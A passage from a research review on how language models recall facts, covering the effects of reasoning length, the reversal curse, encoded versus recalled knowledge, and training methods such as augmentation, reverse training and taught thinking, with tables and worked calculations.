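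Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to invent support for an answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models reasoned about factual questions, allowing them to answer "I don't know". For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently. Several gave more wrong answers, mostly to questions they had previously declined. When the open model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, 95% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to such questions. In one case it invented support and moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

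These results don't contradict the gains above, because Zhao and colleagues compare short thinking with long thinking. They note that turning thinking on can still help. Extra length seems to stop helping quite early, as it did with the dummy text.

They also prove a limit. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers and other facts give no clue to the right one, as with an obscure person's birthday. Let I be the information that the trained weights carry about the answer. However long the model thinks,

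chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

If a question has 1,000 possible answers and the weights hold only one bit of information about which is correct, the model must be wrong at least 80% of the time. Thinking can bring out information that the weights hold, but it can't add any. This fits the finding that thinking recovers few facts that a model never encoded.

### Teaching a model to think for recall

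Ma and Hewitt argue that training on mathematics and code leaves reasoning models worse at recalling facts than they could be. Part of their evidence is that telling models to think step by step raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points across four models and two question sets. The contrast with mathematics is weaker than they suggest, because one of the four models, GPT-5.2, gained only 1.2 points on mathematics.

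They also measured what thinking contributes by default, by forcing three of the models to begin with an empty thinking section and comparing the results with normal thinking. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Question set | Empty thinking | Normal thinking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 24.6 | 30.7 | 6.1 |
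| Olmo 3 7B Think | TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 | 13.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Natural Questions | 23.1 | 28.0 | 4.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8 | 12.7 | 0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8 | 7.4 | 0.6 |

The average gap is 6.9 points, but it ranges from almost nothing in the small distilled model to nearly 15 points. A model given an empty thinking section can still reason in its reply. The distilled model solved 65.5% of competition mathematics problems with an empty thinking section and 64.9% with thinking. A model with 1.5 billion parameters could hardly solve that many without working through them, so it probably wrote its steps in the reply. If models did the same on factual questions, the table understates what writing adds. But these models normally think before answering, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered their scores and widened the gap.

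Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, with thinking allowed. For each question the model wrote eight attempts, and each attempt earned

reward = answer score + 0.1 × (format − 1)

The answer score is 1 if the reply matches a reference answer exactly, 0.5 if the reference answer appears inside a longer reply, and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the reply uses the required answer tags and 0 if it doesn't.

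They scored the replies in two ways. Exact match requires the reply to be a reference answer and nothing else. For the more tolerant measure, another language model picks out the one answer that the reply states most confidently, and the scorer then checks whether that answer contains a reference answer. The supervised column shows results for a version of the model trained to imitate the original model's correct attempts.

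| Test | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Tolerant, before | Tolerant, supervised | Tolerant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Most of the exact-match gain on TriviaQA comes from wording. For a question about which country had the first permanent bungee jumping site, "It was in New Zealand" shows the same knowledge as "New Zealand" but fails exact match. The share of replies that were right by the tolerant measure but wrong by exact match fell from 23.6% before training to 6.4% after. This 17.2-point drop is a change in how the model words its answers, which training encouraged by giving exact answers twice the reward.

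The tolerant measure is therefore the fairer estimate of any improvement in recall, and it gives no extra credit for listing several guesses. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When the trained model was told to think step by step, its exact-match score on Natural Questions fell by 3.1 points while its score on the tolerant measure rose by 1.6.

By the tolerant measure, the gains on other question sets are smaller: 4.2 points on Natural Questions, 2.1 on HotpotQA (whose questions need more than one fact), and 0.6 on SimpleQA, which is small enough to be chance. On StrategyQA, which has true-or-false answers and so needs no tolerant measure, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.5%. The training helps on other kinds of questions, but it helps most on questions like those it used.

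The model may not have learned to think better. Its average thinking length on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many of the questions it newly got right, the correct answer appeared earlier. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model proposed Rabindranath Tagore, then repeatedly named an "Abdul Hamid" and settled on him. The trained model wrote only that the answer was Rudyard Kipling.

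That looks more like better immediate recall than better reasoning. Yang and colleagues obtained gains of 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA from models that wrote no reasoning at all, so a gain of 9.9 points could occur without better reasoning. Testing the trained model with empty thinking would help distinguish the two explanations, but Ma and Hewitt report no such score.

### Silent computation and facts in the context

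The two mechanisms in *Thinking to Recall* relate differently to out-of-context reasoning. When a model answers better after a repeated "Let me think.", it is reasoning out of context with more room to compute, because the context window contains neither the facts nor the steps. Priming brings facts from the weights into the context. Once the model has written the names of nine kings, it can read them as it would read a passage supplied by the user. The tenth name still comes from the weights, but the model now has the written names as a cue.

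An experimenter could compare the checkpoints from before and after a training stage to see whether the stage improved the model's silent inference or only the cues it writes. Both checkpoints would get the same dummy text, and then the same list of facts. If the later checkpoint did better with the dummy text, that would indicate better silent computation or better recall. If it did better only when it wrote its own reasoning, the stage had probably improved what it writes.

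The ability to use empty tokens doesn't seem to depend on reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 had no reinforcement learning for long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 gained 18 points from empty tokens in the Mozart test, and Kimi K2's accuracy on sums of two recalled numbers rose from 27% to 36% when Brauer and colleagues added them. Kimi K2.5, its successor with reasoning training, rose from 39% to 48% with its thinking suppressed. Kimi K2.5 started higher, which may be partly due to other changes in its training, but the empty tokens added about the same number of points to both Kimi models.

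## Reversed questions about facts learned in pre-training

Recall also depends on the direction in which a question asks about a fact. Berglund and colleagues showed this in *The Reversal Curse* without fine-tuning the model. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked GPT-4 ten times per pair to name a child of the parent, and it named the celebrity at least once for only 33% of the pairs.

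The two percentages cover different questions. GPT-4 had already named the parent in all 1,573 pairs, so the comparison on those pairs is 100% against 33%. Allowing ten attempts also helped GPT-4, since the paper elsewhere gives 28%, apparently the average for a single attempt. But the prompt told GPT-4 to reply "I don't know" when it lacked the answer, which may have kept it from giving some names it could have produced. Berglund and colleagues say that a slightly different prompt might raise the score.

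GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo were instruction-tuned chat models, while the Llama-1 models were base models. GPT-3.5-turbo and all the Llama-1 models were much better at naming the parent than the child. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't cause the gap, and it didn't remove the gap from GPT-3.5-turbo. We can't tell from this experiment whether tuning widens or narrows the gap, because the tuned models weren't built from the Llama base models. The models were also scored differently, Llama-1 by the probability of the correct name and GPT-3.5-turbo by the share of correct samples.

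Berglund and colleagues suspect that pre-training text rarely names the parent before the child. Many people write about Tom Cruise and then mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few start with her. They could not check this because the training data is private, but they cite a study by Roger Grosse and others that estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's outputs. Examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than those in the opposite order.

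Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that models still fail on reversed questions after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few items account for most mentions and the rest appear rarely. If 5% of the sentences linking a parent and a celebrity name the parent first, a pair linked in 100 sentences has a 99% chance of appearing in that order at least once, and a pair linked in 10 has a 40% chance.

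### Encoded facts and recalled facts

A celebrity experiment doesn't show whether a model that fails never stored the fact or stored it but can't recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes these two causes in 13 models. For the paper, researchers at Google and the Technion took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write ten questions about each. Every model answered every question eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off.

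One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The page mentions Love and Money before Paterson. A direct question follows that order and asks for the bassist, and a reversed question asks for the band. Each kind of question has two versions, one close to the page's wording and one in everyday language. All four questions are also asked in multiple-choice form.

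The remaining two questions test encoding. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia paragraph up to the word before "Bobby Paterson" and has to continue it. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished sentence. Thinking is off for both, because a model that reasons might work out an answer that its weights don't hold.

For each question, the team computed

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

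and left out the few replies that were only partly right or impossible to grade. A model has encoded a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It recalls the fact only if g is above 0.5 on all four direct and reversed questions. Combining the two tests gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile in four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Recalled? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B |
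|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | never | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | yes | never | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall 24–34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, that falls to 11–12%. Increasing model size mainly improves encoding. As Gemma 3 grows from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, but the share of facts encoded but not immediately recalled rises from 13% to 40%.

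Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the counting rule, since a model needs one success out of two for encoding and four out of four for recall. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of passing any encoding or recall question. If its results are independent, it will be counted as encoding 99% of the facts and recalling 72%. If the two wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, recall rises to 85%. The team found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons, so the 85% figure is probably more realistic. The rule doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 missed 17% of its encoded facts on direct questions alone.

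Rare facts show the same gap between encoding and recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones.

### The gap between directions

Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reversed ones. All 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions.

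The two tests differ too much to show progress, even though a 9-point gap looks small beside GPT-4's failure on two thirds of the celebrity pairs. In the Wikipedia test, the direct order is the order used in one paragraph on one page, and other pages may state the fact the other way round. The reversed questions also contain extra clues so that each has a single answer. For example, one question is which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. A model that knows Cortellesi's films can answer without reversing the fact about the premiere. These clues probably make the measured gap smaller than it would be for a pure reversal.

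Thinking narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2, adding 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reversed ones. The researchers take this as a sign that thinking helps most where immediate recall is weakest. However, thinking recovered a similar share of the missed points in both directions, 12 of 17 (70%) on direct questions and 19 of 26 (73%) on reversed ones. Because GPT-5 had missed more reversed questions without thinking, recovering exactly 70% in both directions would still have narrowed the gap to under 3 points.

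The scores with thinking are also slightly too high. They count a fact as recalled if the model recalls it with thinking on or off, so they include facts that the model gets right without thinking but wrong with it. The researchers acknowledge this for their totals.

With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recovered about 73% of the popular facts it had missed but only 55% of the rare ones. By this measure, a fact's rarity limits the benefit of thinking more than the direction of the question does.

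GPT-5's results also show that recalling a fact in one direction only weakly predicts recalling it in the other. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled about 65% of its encoded facts in both directions. That figure would be 74% if it could directly recall every fact it could recall in reverse, and 61% (the product of the two recall rates, 0.829 × 0.74) if success in the two directions were independent. The real figure is much closer to 61%, although the three rates leave out slightly different sets of ungradable facts. Some overlap above 61% would occur even between unrelated facts of similar fame.

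### Recall or storage

*The Reversal Curse* describes a failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* argues instead that models learn the association in both directions but can't always produce the reversed answer. Its main evidence is that, in multiple-choice tests with four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The paper reasons that a model without the reversed association would have done poorly on the multiple-choice questions too.

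But a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question without being able to recall the fact in reverse. If the question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, the options include Love and Money. The model can start from that name, recall that Paterson formed the band, and match him to the question. This follows the order of the page. A direct multiple-choice question already names the band, so it also requires recall only in that order.

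Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence that models answer multiple-choice questions by starting from the names in the options. They taught each chat model about two groups of invented people, one through sentences with the name first and the other through sentences with the description first, and then asked for the person who fitted a description. For the name-first group, the models could almost never produce the name, but picked it from four options 65–78% of the time. For the description-first group, they produced the name 85–94% of the time, but scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when choosing from four options. If the models went from the description to the name, they should have found multiple choice easy for the description-first group. Starting from the names would explain their low scores, because they could rarely go from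 the name to the description for that group.

Lin and colleagues also asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. On questions about real celebrities, whom the models had learned about in pre-training, 91–98% of the facts they wrote began with a name, even when the question gave only a description. In one case from the invented biographies, a model attached the description to the wrong person on the list and then chose that person.

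Lin and colleagues still see the reversal curse as a failure of backward recall, and they take the multiple-choice scores as proof that models understand that A and B are the same. This is a weaker claim than saying that models have a usable link from B to A.

The encoding test has the same limitation. Both encoding questions ask for the entity that comes later on the page, so a fact counts as encoded if the model can go from the band to Paterson. Neither question tests whether the weights also encode the fact in the other direction. The researchers left out a question in that direction because the paragraph often contains the answer, frequently as the page's title. When a model fails a reversed question about an encoded fact, the failure therefore counts as one of recall by definition. The researchers found the same gap when they included facts that the models had not encoded. This shows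 that the filter didn't create the gap, but it doesn't show what does.

The gains from thinking can't settle the question either. Gekhman and colleagues found that when models think about simple facts, they mostly list candidate answers. A model that lists a few Glasgow bands and recalls the members of each can find the answer using facts only in the direction it learned them.

Other work supports the view that training creates a directional link. Berglund and colleagues note that an update on "A is B" rewards a model only for predicting B after A, and that methods for editing facts inside a model also tend to change a fact in only one direction.

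*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines the internal workings of models that had learned to answer reversed questions. The training methods hid some words of a sentence and made the model fill them in, so it sometimes had to predict the earlier name from the later one. When training never hid the earlier name, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero.

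They then compared the network's internal state just before it answered a forward question with its state just before it answered the reversed one. The two states were far apart for the 20 facts they examined. They also trained a linear probe to recognise the step from a fact to its own reverse. In a version of Gemma 3 trained this way, the probe couldn't distinguish that step from the step to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the network had stored two separate entries instead of one fact that it could retrieve in either direction.

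This result is less conclusive than it sounds. A network's state just before an answer reflects the word about to come, and the two questions have different answers, so the two states would differ even if both drew on a single stored fact. A linear probe also can't rule out a more complicated connection, as the paper acknowledges. The experiments also used facts newly taught to small models, not facts that a large model had seen many times in pre-training.

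Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest why a single shared entry might not form. They trained transformers from scratch on invented facts, most of them in both directions, and tested reversal on facts that had appeared in only one. When each entity was a single symbol of its own, the transformers learned to reverse the facts. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When entities had two-word names, as people often do, and shared parts of those names with other entities, accuracy was 0.0%.

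Wang and Sun suggest two causes. The first is that a transformer represents an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to write the name. So what the model learns about Mary Lee Pfeiffer when predicting her name may not be available when it reads it.

The second cause is interference between similar names. Let a and b be the network's representations of two people, and α and β the activity of the units that produce them. One training step changes a by

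Δa = −η|α|² ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) ∂L/∂b

Here L is the training error and η is the step size. The first term is the correction for a, and the second is a share of the correction for b. If |α|² is 1 and α · β is 0.3, nearly a third of the correction for one person is also applied to the other. The more their names overlap, the larger α · β tends to be.

To test the first cause, the pair trained networks to predict an entity's internal representation instead of its name, and the networks began to reverse facts. Reducing the interference improved the results further, but didn't help ordinary transformers that still predicted names. These experiments used small networks and artificial names. They explain why a network might fail to store a reversible fact, but don't show that large models fail on natural facts for the same reason.

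Models seem to fail on reversed questions because of the order of the names, not because they misunderstand the relation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-style models trained from scratch on invented families. For some families, the models read only sentences such as "A is the father of B". With suitable training, they answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time. That question requires understanding how "father" and "son" relate, but the answer still comes after A, as it did in training. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question started from B. Diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, showed no such drop.

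Together, these results suggest that a model trained on a fact in one order stores it but can recall it only in that order. If so, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* is right that failing a reversed question need not mean the knowledge is missing, but its experiments don't establish that the association works in both directions. Failures on natural facts may have another cause. Most well-known facts appear in both orders somewhere in pre-training, but the model may have seen the reversed order too rarely to recall the fact reliably that way.

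One-way recall is avoidable in these models. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that a 1-billion-parameter model succeeded on about 50% of reversed questions after they changed its fine-tuning data, compared with almost none when it was fine-tuned on forward facts alone.

An experimenter could use a model with public pre-training data, such as Olmo 3, to test whether the link from a reversed question to its answer is weak or missing. They would find facts that appear in the data in only one order, ask the reversed questions for an immediate answer without giving options or a list of candidates, and compare the probability of the correct name with that of similar names. A higher probability for the correct name would suggest that the link exists.

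### What finished models can't show

None of the 13 models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* is a base model, and the paper doesn't compare any model with an earlier checkpoint, so its results can't show how any stage of training affected answers to reversed questions.

The Gemini models and the GPT-5 family learned to think in training, while GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 had to be prompted to reason step by step. This prompting narrowed the gap between forward and reversed questions in both sizes of GPT-4.1 but in none of the four Gemma 3 models. Reasoning training therefore doesn't seem necessary to narrow the gap, at least in a large enough model.

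Reasoning training may make the benefit of thinking more reliable. With thinking on, most of the models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently across the eight attempts. Prompting the three larger Gemma 3 models to reason made them more likely to be right at least once, but less likely to be right every time. The researchers suggest that the benefit for recall may depend on reasoning training, but they call the evidence suggestive because the models also differ in size, data and the rest of their training.

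GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 have encoded almost the same share of the facts, so their immediate answers can be roughly compared. GPT-4.1 recalled 65.7% of all the facts immediately, and GPT-5 recalled 61.6% with thinking off. Thinking then added 10.3 points for GPT-4.1 and 21.5 for GPT-5. The two models aren't known to share a base model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, but it provides no evidence that such training improves immediate recall. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 showed a similar pattern on medical codes and PopQA.

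A search of papers from 2025 onward found none that asks a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same reversed questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues come close by using both versions of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But they gave the base version ordinary training and the tuned version the training with hidden words, so any difference could come from either the tuning or the training method.

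The Wikipedia questions would suit such a test. Base models already continue paragraphs, so the encoding test would be fair to both the base and tuned versions, and solved examples in the prompt could put the direct and reversed questions in a form that a base model can follow. The experimenter would keep only the facts that both versions had encoded, then compare the share of missed answers that tuning repaired for direct and for reversed questions. A smaller gap in percentage points would not show that tuning helps reversed questions in particular, because a general improvement in recall also shrinks the gap, as thinking did for GPT-5.

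## Reversals and syllogisms about facts taught by fine-tuning

Researchers who fine-tune a model on invented facts know whether the training data stated each fact in only one order, which they seldom know for facts from pre-training. They usually use two sets of invented facts, one about celebrities and one about categories of things.

### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up pairs of names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They used three groups of 30 pairs. Sentences about the first group always put the name first, and those about the second put the description first. The third group appeared in both orders in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such facts work both ways. Each fact had 30 wordings per order. The team fine-tuned base versions of GPT-3 on the sentences and then asked about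 the first two groups in ten new wordings per fact. The table gives the accuracy of the largest version, with 175 billion parameters.

| Order in training | Given the name, asked for the description | Given the description, asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because grading required an exact match, which is harder to achieve with a long description than with a name.

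A model might have a weak reversed link that never shows up in its answers, so the team also compared probabilities. Given a description from the name-first group, the models gave the correct name and a random wrong one probabilities that did not differ significantly in any of 12 training runs, three for each of four model sizes. The correct name was slightly less likely on average in 11 of the 12, but all the runs used the same 30 facts, so this is much weaker evidence than 11 independent results.

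More data didn't help. With 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each, the smallest GPT-3 named 99.9% of the people in the description-first group but answered 0.0% of the reversed questions correctly. Llama 7B failed in the same way. The problem extends beyond names. Llama-1 models taught instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" gave the right answer to more than 80% of questions held back for testing. When the instructions put the answer before the question, the models got under 7% right.

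The failure almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Every size of GPT-3 scored between 97% and 100% when it was given three solved examples and then asked for the reverse of one statement. But this comparison favours the prompt, because the model has only one fact to search and can copy the answer from the other half of the sentence, while the fine-tuned model has to pick one fact out of many.

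### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the two conditions more equal by putting the whole set of celebrity sentences in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt. The model still reversed the facts almost perfectly, while the fine-tuned version scored close to zero.

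That score is worse than guessing. The team compared the probability of the correct name with those of three wrong ones and counted the question as right if the correct name came out highest, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model scored near chance before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning pushed the score below chance because the model learned to favor certain names after any description. A score near zero therefore reflects this habit as well as a missing link between the description and the name, and the habit matters for the thinking experiment below.

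Celebrities are isolated facts, whereas most real knowledge hangs together. Lampinen and colleagues therefore built a second test bed from a real hierarchy of 110 animals and objects, with their properties and relations. They replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word, so "dogs are a type of mammal" becomes "gruds are a type of abmes". The model reads 2,200 short articles in the style of Wikipedia, and the questions test four things:

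- rephrasing, which only checks that the model learned the stated facts
- reversal, such as getting from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds"
- syllogism, which combines two facts, such as that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), to conclude that gruds are rony
- held-out categories, about which the articles state only the parent category, so the model has to infer everything else

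If "gruds are rony" is correct, a wrong option might be "gruds are zept", where zept is a property that the articles give to another animal. A model therefore can't find the answer by noticing which words sound right together.

On this benchmark too, the model generally did better with the facts in its prompt than in its weights, most clearly on reversals and syllogisms. Held-out categories remained hard in both conditions. But ordinary fine-tuning scored above chance on reversals, which it never did with celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the articles help. For example, if the articles say that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can work out what eagles are a type of by going from eagles to wings and from wings to birds, without reversing the original sentence.

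Later work explicitly distinguishes strict from non-strict reversals. In a non-strict reversal, the model can use other facts in the training text to reach the answer, while in a strict reversal it has to reverse the one fact it read. The celebrity questions are all strict reversals.

Accuracy with the facts in the prompt isn't a fixed upper limit on accuracy after fine-tuning. When the team replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, Gemini's accuracy with the full data in the prompt fell considerably. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap between the two scores therefore depends on how well a particular model reads long prompts as well as how well it uses what it has stored.

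### Repairs made during training

One way to close the gap is to add the missing conclusions to the training text, which Lampinen and colleagues call augmentation. A language model writes down what follows from each training sentence. For example, given "trillips are taller than zax", it writes that zax are shorter than trillips. In a broader version, the model has the rest of the training set in its prompt and links each document to the others. Fine-tuning on the original text plus the additions beat ordinary fine-tuning throughout and often beat putting the facts in the prompt.

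Golovneva and colleagues change the text more mechanically. Their reverse training uses every training string twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed, but keeps chosen pieces such as names intact. The model therefore has to predict the earlier name from the later one. It does far better on reversed questions than a model given ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Ma and colleagues, whose fine-tuning recipe got a small model to about 50% on reversals, also prove that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts from data prepared their way.

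These repairs improve immediate answers, which thinking alone doesn't do. But augmentation and reverse training work by giving the model something close to the sentence it will later have to produce, so they turn a test of inference into a test of recall. Someone also has to decide in advance which conclusions will matter, and a large body of text supports far more conclusions than anyone could write out.

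### Training a model to think about taught facts

In April 2026, researchers tried the opposite approach with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left the training text unchanged and taught the model, in three stages, to draw the conclusions itself by thinking when it needed them.

In the first stage, the researchers taught the model the facts by fine-tuning it on 7,140 documents. The facts came from a simplified version of the category benchmark, made of 50 copies of a seven-category hierarchy with different nonsense names, for 350 categories in all. They shrank the hierarchy because many questions have several correct answers (abmes include gruds, but also other animals), and a model must find all of them for full credit. The score is F1, as in the path test of Zhang and colleagues, so a model that gives two of four correct answers plus a wrong one gets 0.57.

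In the second stage, the model imitated a few examples of good thinking, drawn from only ten questions. To get these examples, the researchers gave a language model detailed instructions for writing a monologue in which somebody gradually remembers the answer. Because facts are stored in one direction, the writer may recall only facts whose subject is whatever the monologue is currently about. If the stored fact is that A did B and the question is who did B, the writer may recall facts about B but not that A did it. If the facts about B don't lead to the answer, the writer has to bring up possible answers one at a time and check what they remember about each. The instructions also call for occasional mistakes, followed by corrections, and prohibit the phrase "Ah yes!", because it would always come just before the right answer and so reveal it.

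The third stage used reinforcement learning on 974 questions. The model generated its own reasoning and received a reward for correct answers.

The researchers also prepared a second set of hierarchies that shared no names with the first. The model read 7,140 documents about this set in the first stage, but none of the example thinking or practice questions covered it. A good score on the second set would show that the model had learned a way to use stored facts, not just rehearsed those in the first set.

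Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a rewarded answer contains, including facts the model mentions while thinking. Recalling facts from the second set during practice would therefore have strengthened them too. To prevent this, the researchers put a different opening phrase before questions about each set, which kept the model's thinking to that set.

### Separating thinking from reinforcement learning

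If a model does better after all three stages, the gain might come from thinking or simply from practice with feedback. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on immediate answers raised recall of single facts by about 10 points without any thinking. The researchers therefore gave the same kind of practice to models that answered at once. The comparison has these conditions:

| Condition | Where the facts are | Further training |
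|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | weights | none |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | weights | practice on immediate answers |
| Augmentation | weights, with conclusions added to the text | none |
| Augmentation, then reinforcement learning | weights, with conclusions added to the text | practice on immediate answers |
| Thinking | weights | examples of thinking, then practice with thinking |
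| Facts in the prompt | prompt | none |

The second row matters most for immediate answers. Comparing it with the first row shows what reinforcement learning does for a model that can't write before answering. The gap between it and the thinking row shows how much the model gains from writing, but only approximately, because the thinking model also went through the imitation stage. A score for the model after imitation alone would show how much it had learned from the example monologues and how much reinforcement learning added.

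### Syllogisms and non-strict reversals

On syllogisms, the thinking model did almost as well as a model with the facts in its prompt, and much better than the models that had practised answering immediately. Both results held on the second set of hierarchies, which the thinking model had never practised on.

It makes sense that thinking helps so much here, because it lets the model recall each fact in the direction it learned it. To find out whether gruds are rony, the model can write that gruds are a type of abmes and then that abmes are rony. Two-hop questions require the same chaining.

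Thinking models also did better than immediate-answer models on non-strict reversals, for both sets of hierarchies. The reason is probably the same as for syllogisms, since the model can replace a non-strict reversal with a chain of forward steps. The gains were largest on questions that required several steps.

Augmentation helped only on the hierarchies whose conclusions the researchers had added to the training text. On the second set, the augmented model failed about as completely as the ordinarily fine-tuned one. The researchers present this result as an important advantage of thinking, and it does show that adding conclusions to the text didn't teach the model to draw new ones.

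The comparison is slightly unfair to augmentation, though, because a developer who added new documents to a model's training could augment those as well. Augmentation takes extra computation once, during training, while thinking takes it on every question. The second set also closely resembled the first, with the same depth and branching. The researchers changed only the names and a property in five of the seven categories. A thinking model that had learned a search routine suited to small seven-category trees would pass this test. The test doesn't show whether the model could do the harder task of searching a large and irregular body of facts, such as a company's manuals.

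### Strict reversals: listing names and checking them

Thinking helped much less on strict reversals. The researchers tested these in the category benchmark and also with the celebrities, using 120 names. The model saw both orders for 30 people, only the description first for 30, and only the name first for 60. It practised on 30 of those 60 and was tested on the other 30. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed completely, even with 16 attempts at each question. With thinking, it got some right, but far fewer than when the facts were in its prompt, and its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low.

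One of its successes shows how it found answers. The question described a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model first considered an architect, Cassidy Hammond, and rejected her because designing a floating city isn't diving. After rejecting 22 people, including a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer and an astronaut, it came to Dominic Mullins and remembered that he was the free-diver. It checked a few more people before giving his name.

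The researchers call this generating and verifying. The model writes a name, recalls the description that followed that name in training, and compares it with the one in the question. It recalls facts only in the direction it learned them, and both descriptions are in the context window when it compares them. The thinking therefore works around the failure without teaching the model the reversed link, from description to name. Lin and colleagues found something similar in multiple-choice tests, where the options supplied the names.

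This method works only if the model can produce the right name. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make the model more likely to write a name that appears only in the part of an example it reads, and never in the part it has to write. The researchers therefore added 120 training examples that ask for a random name from the set, with no description. These examples teach the model to produce every name without revealing which description goes with it.

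The hidden-word training of Coda-Forno and colleagues, which reached up to 86.4% on reversed celebrity questions, also worked only if the model sometimes had to write the name. But in that training the model sometimes filled in a name with its description in view, which comes close to teaching the reversed fact directly, while a request for a random name reveals much less about that fact.

### How far a search can get

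A simple calculation shows why the method works only some of the time. Suppose the model tries 40 of the 120 names, each equally likely to be the right one, and recognises the right person 90% of the time when it gets to them. Ignoring any wrong names it accepts by mistake, its chance of success is

(40 / 120) × 0.9 = 0.30

These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that the method works only if the model reaches the right name and then remembers the right description.

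If the model accepts 2% of the wrong names it checks and stops at the first name it accepts, its chance of success falls from 30% to about 21%. Searching all 120 names would raise that to only about 34%, compared with 90% if it never accepted a wrong name, because it would usually accept a wrong person before reaching the right one. Continuing the search after finding a match, as the model did with Dominic Mullins, gives it a chance to notice such a mistake.

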